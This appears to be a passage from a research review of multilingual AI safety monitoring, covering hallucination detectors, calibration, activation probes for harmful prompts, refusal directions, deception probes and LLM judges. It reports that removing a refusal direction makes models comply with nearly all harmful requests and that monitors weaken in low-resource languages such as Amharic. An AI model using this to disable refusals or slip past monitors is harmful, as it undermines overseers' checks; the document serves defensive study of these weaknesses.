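A detector trained only on English was close to guessing in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. It also lost most of its value in German, which has plenty of training data, so poor transfer between languages is as much a problem as scarce text. One detector trained on all five languages did nearly as well as five separate ones, but it still needs labelled answers in each language. Detectors based on repeated samples, such as semantic entropy, don't need labels for training, but Datta and colleagues found them less accurate than the trained detectors in every language.

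### From English to Arabic

In Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, the same question gets a different answer for each of six models. They used 772 questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions, in English and in Arabic translation. Their detector reads how a model's activations and attention change from layer to layer, together with its token probabilities. Because token probabilities run lower in Arabic, they rescaled the inputs separately for each language so that both had the same distribution. This takes unlabelled Arabic answers but no labels. All the AUROC values below are for Arabic answers:

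| Model | Detector trained on Arabic | Detector trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Aya | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Ministral | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| ALLaM | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SILMA | 0.79 | 0.43 |

The English detector lost no performance in Arabic with Phi-4-mini, but with SILMA it did worse than guessing and would mostly flag true answers. Transfer was worst for SILMA and ALLaM, the two models optimised for Arabic, perhaps because they represent Arabic and English more separately. Language doesn't fully explain ALLaM's result, however, because a detector trained on a different set of Arabic questions also failed on these, with an AUROC of 0.44. The same experiment gave 0.74 for SILMA.

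The test has only 193 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Arabic is also not a low-resource language. Still, the spread from 0.43 to 0.78 is wide enough to show that successful transfer in one model does not mean it will succeed in another.

Kyriakou and colleagues' French probes often transferred well to other languages, while the English detectors in Datta and colleagues' study mostly failed. The difference may come from the layers used as well as the language. Datta and colleagues read the last layer, while Kyriakou and colleagues let the probe weight all of them. Removing middle layers made the French probe worse in other languages, and removing late ones sometimes made it better. This explanation is still a guess because nobody has compared the two designs on the same questions, though work on calibration also suggests it.

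### Confidence in the middle layers

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey of calibration, covering more than 100 languages. It tested eight families of open models on human-translated multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3, ECE was 0.05 in English and averaged 0.23 in 14 other languages, while AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.64. On a reading test in 122 languages, AUROC tended to be higher in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.66).

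Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya, a model built to be multilingual, was overconfident in every language, including English. A confidence threshold set in English would therefore make Llama 3 defer too often in other languages.

Llama 3's ECE in Yoruba was 0.08, the lowest of the 14. But its accuracy was 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and its AUROC was 0.58.

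Zhou and colleagues then looked for better scores inside the models. They applied the model's output step, which normally turns the last layer's activations into token probabilities, to every layer and recorded the probability each layer gave the model's final answer. In English, calibration improved up to the last layer, but in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier (from layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3) and then got worse. The researchers suspect that training mostly in English has specialised the final layers for English output.

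Using one earlier layer for all languages cut Llama 3's average ECE from 0.22 to 0.14. Choosing a separate set of layers for each language and averaging them cut it to 0.06 and raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73. The higher AUROC means the method improved the ranking of answers as well as the scale of the scores. The method requires no training, but choosing the layers requires labelled questions in each language, apparently about 1,000 in this study. On a set of mathematics problems, the method halved ECE in other languages, from 0.38 to 0.19, but raised it in English from 0.15 to 0.18.

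### What instruction tuning does to confidence

Instruction tuning, which trains a raw language model to follow requests, can damage calibration even in languages missing from the tuning data. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three small open models on data in high-resource languages and tested them on Global-MMLU in 42 languages. In the worst case, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy rose from 33% to 37%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.05 to 0.32. In Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning data, confidence rose without any gain in accuracy.

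Label smoothing brought Gemma's expected calibration error (ECE) back down to 0.04, while accuracy stayed at 37%. Ordinary training sets the target probability for the correct token at 100%. A smoothing rate of 0.1 lowers that target to slightly over 90% and spreads the remainder evenly over all other tokens. The method needs no data in the low-resource language, but developers have to apply it during training.

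Du and colleagues got a different result in November 2026 with decision models, which developers tune to return a probability for each option of a fixed question. Before tuning, Gemma 4's confidence was as high in other languages as in English, although its accuracy was lower. Ordinary tuning reduced this excess confidence, but label smoothing slightly increased it. However, Huang and colleagues report the calibration error for all languages together, while Du and colleagues report how much overconfidence grows relative to English, so smoothing could improve the first measure without changing the second. The increase Du and colleagues saw, from 1.1 to 1.8 points, is also within what they treat as noise.

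### Rescaling confidence in each language

Among the 25 finished decision models that Du and colleagues tested, accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower outside English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. Overconfidence grew in 301 of 325 combinations of model and language. The average increase was 1.6 points, but on safety questions in Swahili it was 11.6 points.

The standard repair is temperature scaling. It divides the raw value z of every option by a number T before converting the values to probabilities:

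P(option i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If a model gives two options raw values of 2 and 0, its confidence in the first is 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. The preferred option stays the same, so accuracy does not change. An engineer picks the T that best fits a set of labelled answers.

Using one temperature for all languages is unreliable. Zhou and colleagues found that it raised Llama 3's average ECE slightly, from 0.22 to 0.23, because the languages needed different corrections. In Du and colleagues' models, a temperature fitted in English turned overconfidence of 2.7 points in the other languages into underconfidence of 2.1 points.

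Fitting T separately for each language works better, provided there are enough labels. Before scaling, ECE averaged 0.041 across 13 languages. It did not improve with 50 labelled items per language, but fell to 0.032 with 200 and 0.029 with 500. The best possible temperature would have given 0.027, so further labels would add little. For the two models built on Qwen3.5, however, ECE rose from 0.048 to 0.089 even with 500 items.

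These figures pool all tasks in a language, so overconfidence on one task can cancel underconfidence on another. A single temperature per language corrects calibration across the pooled tasks but may leave safety questions badly calibrated. An operator who cares mainly about safety questions needs labeled examples of them in that language, not just labeled examples from other tasks.

The methods differ in when they need labels. Token probabilities, stated confidence, agreement between samples and transferred probes can all produce a score in a new language without labels in that language. Someone still has to label answers in the language to determine what a given score means there or which threshold gives an acceptable error rate. Conformal thresholds add a statistical guarantee but also need labels. Training a probe in the language itself requires many more, such as the 2,000 per task in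 Bengali.

Resetting the threshold takes about as many labels as temperature scaling. Du and colleagues wanted 95% of accepted answers to be right in every language. On average, 93.7% were right with thresholds fitted on 50 labelled items, and 94.7% with 200. Because the scores also rank answers worse outside English, reaching this accuracy meant accepting fewer answers. Of 1,000 Tamil questions, the English threshold accepts about 800 answers, 80 of them wrong. The Tamil threshold accepts 600, 30 of them wrong, and the other 400 questions must go to a person or another system. In English, about 140 would have to.

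Separate thresholds had a similar cost in the three commercial classifiers that Yao and colleagues tested. With each language's threshold set for 5% errors, the classifiers could handle these shares of requests automatically:

| Classifier | English | Average of 50 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna (OpenAI) | 58% | 41% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 81% | 63% |
| Perplexity Decider | 87% | 68% |

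The difference appeared even though gpt-6-luna was well calibrated, with an ECE within 1.8 points of the English figure in every language. Calibrated scores are lower on average in a language where the model makes more mistakes. Because the scores only partly separate right answers from wrong ones, the right answers get lower scores too.

These requests were translated from English, which might have favoured English. Yao and colleagues therefore compared 622 requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages with human translations into English. Among requests that the classifier got right in both languages, the English versions passed the 0.9 threshold 25 to 33 percentage points more often. An older, openly available classifier trained on labelled requests in all 51 languages favoured English by only 1.8 points on the original 1,000 requests, though it made more errors on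 the requests it handled.

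## Probes that read a model's internal activations

In a low-resource language, a probe trained on English and other high-resource languages usually still ranks harmful prompts above ordinary harmless ones, but its scores are lower, which a new threshold can correct. When the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, however, an English probe does much worse in Swahili and Telugu and performs close to chance in Amharic, and no threshold can fix this. Researchers disagree about which of these results is more informative about the models. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, because outsiders cannot read the activations of closed ones.

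### Building the probe

The simplest probe takes only two averages. An engineer runs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model and records h(x), the activations at the last token of each prompt x in one chosen layer. If μ_H is the average over the harmful prompts and μ_N the average over the harmless ones, then

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

s(x) = h(x) · v

Here v is the harmfulness direction, scaled to length 1, and s(x) is the prompt's score. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with a harmless average of (1, 2) and a harmful average of (4, 6). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with activations (3, 5) scores 5.8, which is closer to the harmful average's score of 7.2 than to the harmless average's score of 2.2.

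A logistic probe learns its weights instead. It computes p(x) = σ(w·h(x) + b), and training picks the w and b that minimise

loss = −Σ [ y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x)) ] + a penalty on large weights

where y is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. Training can reduce the weight of activations that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, which a difference of averages cannot do. But the probe has thousands of weights, and researchers often have only a few hundred prompts, so it can also learn accidents of the training set. The penalty limits this.

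Both methods pick up anything that differs between the two sets of prompts. If the harmful prompts are mostly about weapons and the harmless ones mostly about recipes, the probe may detect the topic rather than the harm. Much of the disagreement between studies results from this confounding.

### Refusal directions in other languages

The same subtraction can produce a refusal direction, which governs whether the model declines. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, computed one from English prompts and tested it in 14 languages. They first discarded harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse. Then they chose the layer and token position where removing the direction reduced refusals most. With r as the direction (length 1) and x as the activations at any token, the two interventions are

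removal: x′ = x − (r·x) r

addition: x′ = x + α r

where α sets the strength. For the tests, they used Google Translate to turn a set of English prompts into 13 languages, a collection they call PolyRefuse, with 572 harmful test prompts per language.

Removing the English refusal direction made every tested model comply with far more harmful requests in every language where it had previously refused reliably. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, raising compliance to near or above 90%. Refusal was already unreliable in Yoruba, where Llama 3.1-8B complied with 83% of harmful requests before any direction was removed, compared with 2% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B cut compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

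These experiments show that the direction controls refusal. A monitor, however, needs harmful prompts to score higher than harmless ones. Wang and colleagues found that the two kinds of prompt form clear clusters in English but overlap more in other languages, which is a weakness for monitoring. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama it was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. The score is a poor guide to refusal, though, since Llama complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German despite the low score there.

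Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. These are the shares of harmful requests that the model complied with:

| Language | Unmodified | English direction removed | English direction added | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 100% | – | 0.36 |
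| Belarusian | 25% | 100% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Tajik | 92% | 99% | 43% | 0.07 |
| Bashkir | 88% | 98% | 41% | 0.05 |

The English direction halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik, so it still has an effect in languages where the model hardly ever refuses. Directions computed from those two languages were much less useful. Removing the Bashkir direction was meant to raise compliance, but it left English compliance at 6% and lowered Bashkir compliance from 88% to 72%. For a language like Bashkir, the English direction seems a better starting point than one computed from the language itself.

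Ivanova also compared the directions layer by layer. The English direction works best at layer 30, where the Bashkir direction is at right angles to it. The Bashkir direction is most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction is most similar to it at layers 20 to 25. A probe that reads the same layer in every language could therefore miss a signal that appears at a different layer. The study covers one model, and Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, not of the three languages themselves.

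### Lower scores in low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues asked whether models that fail to refuse harmful prompts also fail to detect the harm. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1-8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. (Newer commercial models no longer follow this pattern consistently.) Qwen's refusal rate fell most, from 85.6% in high-resource languages to 28.8% in low-resource ones, and was 4.4% in Amharic.

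The team then computed a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages together and used it to score prompts in all the others. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance even in the worst cases. Some of the highest values were for languages in which the model seldom refused, which means that the activations often contain a usable sign that a prompt is harmful even when the model answers it. AUROC was calculated from the benchmark's own labels, so it does not depend on the judge model that counted refusals.

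In all three models, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, though more of it had to be added for low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that the signal fails to trigger refusals, rather than that it is missing.

The lower scores are mostly a case of the shifted-scores failure, but in languages with an AUROC near 0.85, the probe also separates harmful from harmless prompts less well. If harmful and harmless scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 detects only 43% of harmful prompts at a false alarm rate of 5%, compared with 95% for a probe with an AUROC of 0.99.

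### Resetting the threshold with a few examples

To reset the threshold, Aziz and colleagues take an equal number of harmful and harmless prompts in the new language, score them, and pick the cutoff that gives the highest F1 on those examples. Without any examples, they use the cutoff from the high-resource languages. That cutoff worked badly for Qwen and Llama, but one or two examples per class often improved results on held-out prompts.

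A small number of examples can help set a threshold because a threshold is a single number. Computing a new direction from the same examples requires estimating thousands of numbers, and when there were few examples this usually did worse than adjusting the threshold. The best version used ten directions instead of one. It extracted them from the separate directions of the high-resource languages and trained a logistic classifier on each prompt's ten scores.

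A few examples cannot establish a low false alarm rate. A threshold that produces no false alarms on 32 harmless prompts could still have a true rate of up to about 9%.

The team used the classifier to steer the model. If a prompt's score is above the threshold, the system adds the harmfulness direction in one layer, which makes a refusal more likely. If the score is below, it removes the direction. The team summarises the result as refusal selectivity:

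selectivity = harmful prompts refused (%) − harmless prompts refused (%)

A model that refuses everything or refuses nothing scores 0. The table shows averages over six low-resource languages. CAST, an earlier steering method given the same data, was the best of the competing methods.

| Method | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| CAST, with 32 examples per class | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
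| New method, high-resource threshold | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| New method, with 32 examples per class | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

The best competing method averaged 33.6, no better than the unmodified models, so the gap between it and 54.5 is less impressive than it looks. The gain over the unmodified models is almost as large, at 20.5 points, and is a more meaningful comparison.

Llama got worse with the high-resource threshold, most likely because the intervention treats prompts that score below the threshold as harmless and removes the direction that would have produced a refusal. Scores run low in low-resource languages, so many harmful prompts fall below the threshold. In Khmer, Llama's refusals of harmful prompts fell from 44.8% to 25.3%, and with 32 local examples per class they rose to 58.2%. A filter that only blocks flagged prompts could not cause such a drop, because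 a missed prompt would leave the model's own refusals unchanged.

The 32 examples moved the threshold and were also added to the logistic classifier's training data, so the improvement to 54.5 can't be attributed to the new threshold alone. The paper's text says that the local examples determine the threshold, but its pseudocode sets it using all the training data, where 64 local prompts would be mixed with about 4,000 others and barely affect it. When reusing the method, it would be better to set the threshold on local examples only.

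For a monitor, the classifier's results matter more than the steering results. After calibration with 32 examples per class, the classifier flagged 85% of harmful prompts in the six languages for Qwen, 91% for Gemma and 68% for Llama. In Amharic, it flagged 84% for Qwen, but Qwen refused only 32% even with the direction added. Blocking flagged prompts outright would therefore stop far more of them than steering would. Under steering, the three models refused an average of 12.7% of harmless prompts, but this is only a rough guide to how many false alarms blocking would cause.

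Examples from one low-resource language sometimes help in others. For Gemma, they gave an average F1 of 0.908 in the other five low-resource languages, compared with 0.912 in the same language. For Llama, the figures were 0.628 and 0.804, so an operator could not rely on examples from a neighbouring language.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

All these results come from tests whose harmless prompts are easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. PolyRefuse takes its harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Two further tests by Aziz and colleagues, on MultiJail and on a set of Indonesian prompts, use new harmful prompts but keep the Alpaca ones for comparison. A probe could do well on all of these tests by recognising violent or criminal topics.

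Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested whether the result holds under harder comparisons. They trained logistic probes only on English and applied them to nine other languages without further training or calibration. The easy condition used 200 harmful prompts from AdvBench, one of the sources of PolyRefuse, and 250 harmless prompts from Alpaca. In the hard condition, both the harmful and harmless prompts came from XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, using the layer that worked best in English for each condition.

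The last column shows chrF, a translation score from 0 to 100 that compares the English original with a version translated into the language and back.

| Language | AUROC, easy (Qwen) | AUROC, hard (Qwen) | AUROC, hard (Aya) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 | – |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 72.8 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 | 67.6 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 62.4 |
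| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 | 67.7 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 | 72.0 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 | 68.6 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 | 61.9 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 | 55.5 |

With easy negatives, the probe transfers almost perfectly, as in the work by Aziz and colleagues. With hard negatives, it still works very well in French but loses most of its value in the three low-resource languages. If the scores are again normally distributed with equal spread, moving from easy to hard negatives lowers the Swahili detection rate from about 96% to 30% at a 5% false-alarm rate. The Amharic rate falls to about 8%, barely better than flagging 5% of prompts at random. Detection falls because the probe separates positives from negatives less well, not because the scores shift.

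The paper describes XSTest incorrectly. It calls the 200 harmful prompts "safe requests" written to resemble unsafe ones, which would leave no harmful prompts in the test. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, such as questions about how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts that contrast with them. The paper's prompt counts match these, so the experiment probably used the right labels and the mistake is only in the text.

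The translation is a more serious problem. Balani and Panda used a small open translation model with 600 million parameters, and no speaker of the languages checked its output. In XSTest, a harmful prompt often differs from a harmless one by only a word or two. If the model translates "kill a process" as "kill" with a vague object, the prompt may become harmful, and a probe that flags it will be marked wrong because the prompt is still labeled harmless.

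The chrF score would not reveal such errors, because it counts overlapping runs of characters and most of the sentence would still match. Translating back into English can even restore a distinction that was unclear in Telugu, if the model picks the more common reading. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese have similar chrF scores, but between the easy and hard conditions AUROC falls by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. This shows that overall similarity to the English text cannot explain the loss. Balani and Panda take it as evidence that translation quality cannot explain the loss either, but the scores don't support that broader claim. Native speakers would have to read the pairs to judge whether the difference between them survived.

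The design has other weaknesses. The easy and hard conditions use different harmful prompts as well as different harmless ones, so the choice of harmless prompts may not explain the whole drop. The team trained each probe on all 450 English prompts and tested it on translations of the same prompts. The probe might do well in French partly because a translated prompt produces activations like those of its English original. This overlap can't fully explain the French result, since the probe reached 0.997 on held-out English prompts, but it may exaggerate the gap between French and Amharic. The probe also always reads the layer that is best for English, and the layer shifts that Ivanova found suggest that another layer might work better in some languages.

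Tokenizer fertility could also be involved. Balani and Panda measured it as tokens per word of the English original. On Qwen's tokenizer it ranges from 1.1 in Mandarin to 8.2 in Telugu. They suggest that when the tokenizer splits a prompt into many tokens, less of the harmfulness signal may reach the last token, which is the only one the probe reads.

Fertility correlates with AUROC loss at 0.59 in Qwen and 0.72 in Aya, but only the Aya correlation is statistically significant. Resource tier correlates significantly with the loss in both models after controlling for chrF (partial correlations of 0.70 and 0.71), but not after also controlling for fertility (0.28 and 0.42). Fertility is not significant either after controlling for tier and chrF. Nine languages are too few to separate three such closely related explanations. The Hindi result is evidence against fertility as the sole cause, since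 Qwen needs slightly more tokens per English word in Hindi than in Amharic, but the loss in Hindi is only 0.069.

Both sets of results can be right. The activations may show that a Swahili prompt concerns violence without showing clearly whether the user wants to commit or prevent it. A probe reading those activations would catch many harmful prompts among ordinary traffic, but its false alarms would fall mainly on people with legitimate questions about dangerous subjects, such as nurses asking about overdoses. How much this matters depends on how many such people use the product.

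Even in English, a probe's score on harmless prompts that are easy to tell from harmful ones is weak evidence of how it will do on the hardest cases. Balani and Panda cite a 2026 study by Schwarz in which a difference-of-means probe scored above 0.99 when the harmful and harmless prompts came from separate sources, but only 0.59 to 0.69 when they were matched for topic and wording.

I would settle nothing here without better data.

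The missing experiment is to have native speakers write matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in languages such as Swahili and Amharic, then test both the English probe and the pooled high-resource direction on them. Training a probe on some of those pairs would also show whether the activations lack the distinction or the English probe fails to detect it. English confidence probes sometimes failed to detect a signal that was present in the activations, as with Qwen3 in Japanese.

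### Four African languages at one layer

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reaches the most pessimistic conclusion and uses better translations. Its dataset, LoDNA, extends Do-Not-Answer to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Do-Not-Answer is an English set of questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected machine translations to produce a literal version of each prompt, then wrote a localised version with local references and idiom. They also checked one another's work.

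The study computes a difference of means in English, r_en, and another in each target language, r_L, both at layer 16. It then asks how much of the English difference reappears:

retained signal = 100 × (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en)

A value of 100% means that harmful and harmless prompts are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. At 0% their averages coincide, and a negative value means that harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones on average. These are the results for the literal translations:

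| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama keeps more than 10%. Localised prompts gave similar figures, with 27.7% for that combination.

A probe may still work in a language that retains little of the signal, because its accuracy also depends on how much individual prompts vary, which the measure ignores. Suppose the two English averages are 10 units apart and another language retains 10%, or 1 unit. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC is 0.76. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the AUROC is 0.99, and the probe would work well with a lower threshold. The study also applied an English logistic probe to the other languages, but its main results describe the probe's confidence, not its accuracy.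 Low confidence in Hausa and Twi could come from shifted scores, weaker separation or both.

The negative values are harder to explain. If harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones, the English direction should rank them worse than chance, at least when the two groups have similar spread. Yet Aziz and colleagues found useful ranking in Swahili and Amharic with models from the same families. The choice of layer may explain the difference for Llama, where they used layer 10, but it is a poor explanation for Qwen, where they used layer 15. The use of English alone is not a sufficient reason either, because the English probe that Balani and Panda trained on Qwen did very well in Swahili with easy negatives.

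Differences in the prompts are a more likely cause. The two studies use different harmful requests, and a difference of means also depends on the harmless prompts used for comparison. If those differ in topic or style between English and Hausa, the two directions will diverge even if the model represents harm identically. Broken text is another possible cause, especially in Amharic, where the tokenizer splits words into many fragments. To find out, someone would have to report AUROC on LoDNA for each layer, a fairly small addition to the work.

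The paper also reports that the literal and localised directions within a language are nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996. Both directions start from the same average of harmless prompts, so any general difference between the harmful prompts and that average raises the similarity. The figure is therefore weak evidence that local idiom makes no difference to a probe.

### Training on many languages at once

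A developer can avoid relying on English by training the probe on translations. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, did this with Llama 3.3 70B. They first looked for the layer where a sentence and its translation produce the most similar activations, using a measure they call the U-Score:

U-Score = average similarity of sentences to their own translations − average similarity of sentences to translations of other sentences

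The similarity is the cosine between the two sets of activations, averaged over the tokens of each sentence. Subtracting the second term matters because all sentences may have similar activations in some layers. The score was highest at layer 57 of 81. On four tests of toxic text, a classifier reading that layer was right 73% of the time, compared with 59% for one reading the last layer.

OMNIGuard's classifier is a small neural network with two hidden layers. Verma and colleagues translated 2,800 labelled English examples into 52 other languages and 20 ciphers such as base64, then trained the classifier on half of the resulting languages. OMNIGuard averaged 86.2% accuracy over 53 natural languages. On languages left out of the training, it averaged 81.9%, compared with 75.1% for a version of the PolyGuard text filter that the team trained on the same languages. It also classified a set of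 prompts in 0.04 seconds, while the fastest text filter took 4.85 seconds.

Accuracy does not distinguish missed harmful prompts from false alarms. Several of the test sets, including MultiJail and AdvBench, contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the detection rate. OMNIGuard reached 93.8% on MultiJail. On two translated collections that also contain harmless text, it scored 76.7% and 75.1%, slightly below PolyGuard, an ordinary monitor, which scored 78.3% and 76.5%. OMNIGuard's advantage therefore comes mostly from flagging more harmful prompts, and these averages do not show how many extra false alarms it raises.

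OMNIGuard's accuracy in a language also tends to rise with how well the underlying model can tell positive from negative reviews in that language. A probe can only use what the model computes, so it is likely to be less reliable in languages the model understands poorly. When trained on the same high-resource data and the same local examples, the ten-direction classifier from Aziz and colleagues matched or beat OMNIGuard in low-resource languages, with the clearest advantage on Qwen. A larger classifier apparently doesn't make up for a poorer choice of which activations to read.

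### Deception probes

Some probes are meant to detect lies by the model rather than harmful requests by the user. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports that one such probe transfers perfectly from English to Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, with an AUROC of 1.000 in all four.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, and questions about capital cities. For each question, one prompt asked for the answer plainly, and another told the model to play a fiction game in which it had to give a false answer. The probe's input was a list of similarities between each activation and those from 48 fixed English prompts, rather than the raw activation. To rule out an effect of prompt length, Nyoma padded the plain prompts with filler until they were as long as the others, and the result did not change.

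The probe may still have detected the instruction rather than the lie. Every lying prompt contained a version of the same fiction game and no honest prompt did, so a probe that recognised a request for role-play in five languages would also score 1.000. A second set of experiments, in which Nyoma trained probes on the fiction game and tested them on a bluffing game in English, or the reverse, points to this problem. AUROC averaged 0.87 within a model family.

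The five languages all have plenty of training data, and the model was instructed to lie. The result may be encouraging for a deception monitor in German, but it gives little reason to trust one in Amharic, or one used on a model that deceives to pursue its own goals.

### Probes in commercial models

Kramár and colleagues list nine kinds of test data for the probes that Google runs in Gemini, covering short and very long prompts, multi-turn conversations, known jailbreaks and automated attacks. None of the nine is defined by language, and the main results give no separate error rates for languages such as Hindi or Swahili.

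Their other tests show that a probe can fail badly on input unlike its training data. A simple linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of short requests for help with cyberattacks and 99% of those hidden in very long prompts, where a few harmful tokens barely changed the average. The team chose a probe that computes averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed only 3% of the requests in long prompts, even though it wasn't trained on long prompts.

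These probes also raised more false alarms on hard negatives, in this case harmless questions about security, than on ordinary prompts. The simple linear probe wrongly flagged 11% of the security questions and 1% of the ordinary prompts, and the chosen probe flagged 6.7% and 0.7%. A comparison between languages would need both kinds of harmless prompt, because a probe could have similar false alarm rates on ordinary prompts in every language and still flag many more harmless security questions in one language than in another.

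Tokenizer fertility might also affect the new design. A window of ten tokens holds about eight English words, but it would hold roughly one Amharic word at the fertility Somide measured for GPT-5's tokenizer. The effect could be small, because Gemini has its own tokenizer and a token's activations also carry information from the text before it. Google could easily measure the effect by running translations of the existing attack prompts and security questions and checking both error rates at the current threshold.

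## Language models used as judges of other models

Most of the unsafe rates in the earlier sections come from judge models, so an unreliable judge weakens the evidence about every other monitor. Judges usually agree with people less often in other languages than in English, but the drop varies a lot between studies. It is small when each response clearly refuses or clearly complies, and larger when responses mix warnings with help or make little sense.

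### What a judge does

A judge's prompt contains the user's request, the model's response and a rubric, which is a list of criteria or a description of each possible grade. In ROK-FORTRESS, the rubric is a list of yes-or-no questions about the help a response gives. Lee and colleagues had three judges each write out their reasoning and then answer every question. They used another model to extract the answers and took the majority answer to each question.

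An operator can use the same set-up to check live responses before users see them, in which case a wrong verdict affects one conversation. In a safety test, wrong verdicts add up to a wrong published rate, which may lead a developer to conclude that a model needs no further work in that language. Developers also train guard models, including PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, on labels from language models, so the guards can reproduce a judge's errors.

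Some judges refuse to grade harmful material. Claude Opus 4.5 gave verdicts on only 77% of the cases Lee and colleagues used to check their judges, while o4-mini graded them all. The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample, because a judge presumably refuses the most harmful responses most often.

### Cohen's kappa

The share of cases on which a judge and a person agree can be misleading, because two graders who both call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

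κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose a person and a judge each label 10 of 100 responses harmful, but only 5 responses get that label from both. They also agree that 85 are harmless, so observed agreement (pₒ) is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A judge that labeled all 100 responses harmless would also agree with the person 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

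Kappa also depends on how common harmful responses are. A judge that detects 90% of harmful responses and flags 5% of harmless ones has a kappa of 0.85 if 40% of responses are harmful, and 0.74 if only 10% are. A lower kappa in another language can therefore result from a different proportion of harmful responses, even if the judge handles both languages equally well.

### From English to Korean

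To check their judges, Lee and colleagues had two people answer 1,489 rubric questions about responses to 97 tasks in several versions. The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.87, which is a practical ceiling for a judge. These are the kappas of six judges against the human consensus:

| Judge | English | Translated Korean | Korean, set in Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
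| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Kanana 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Solar Open | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of 14 judges in English and seventh in translated Korean, although the top seven were close together. Models developed in Korea did not always judge well in Korean. Kakao's Kanana 2 did about as well on translated prompts as on English ones, but Solar Open had the lowest kappa on prompts set in Korea. Part of the general decline in Korean may come from a change in the base rate, since most models gave less harmful responses in Korean.

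The team then compared all 2,024 possible panels of three judges. The panel that did best in English had an F1 (here on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.88 in English and 0.75 on Korean prompts set in Korea. A different panel reached 0.86 on those Korean prompts, so most of the loss came from choosing the judges on English data. However, judging by the totals, only about 36 of the 97 tasks had a version set in Korea, and a panel picked as the best of 2,024 on so few tasks will score higher than it would on new tasks.

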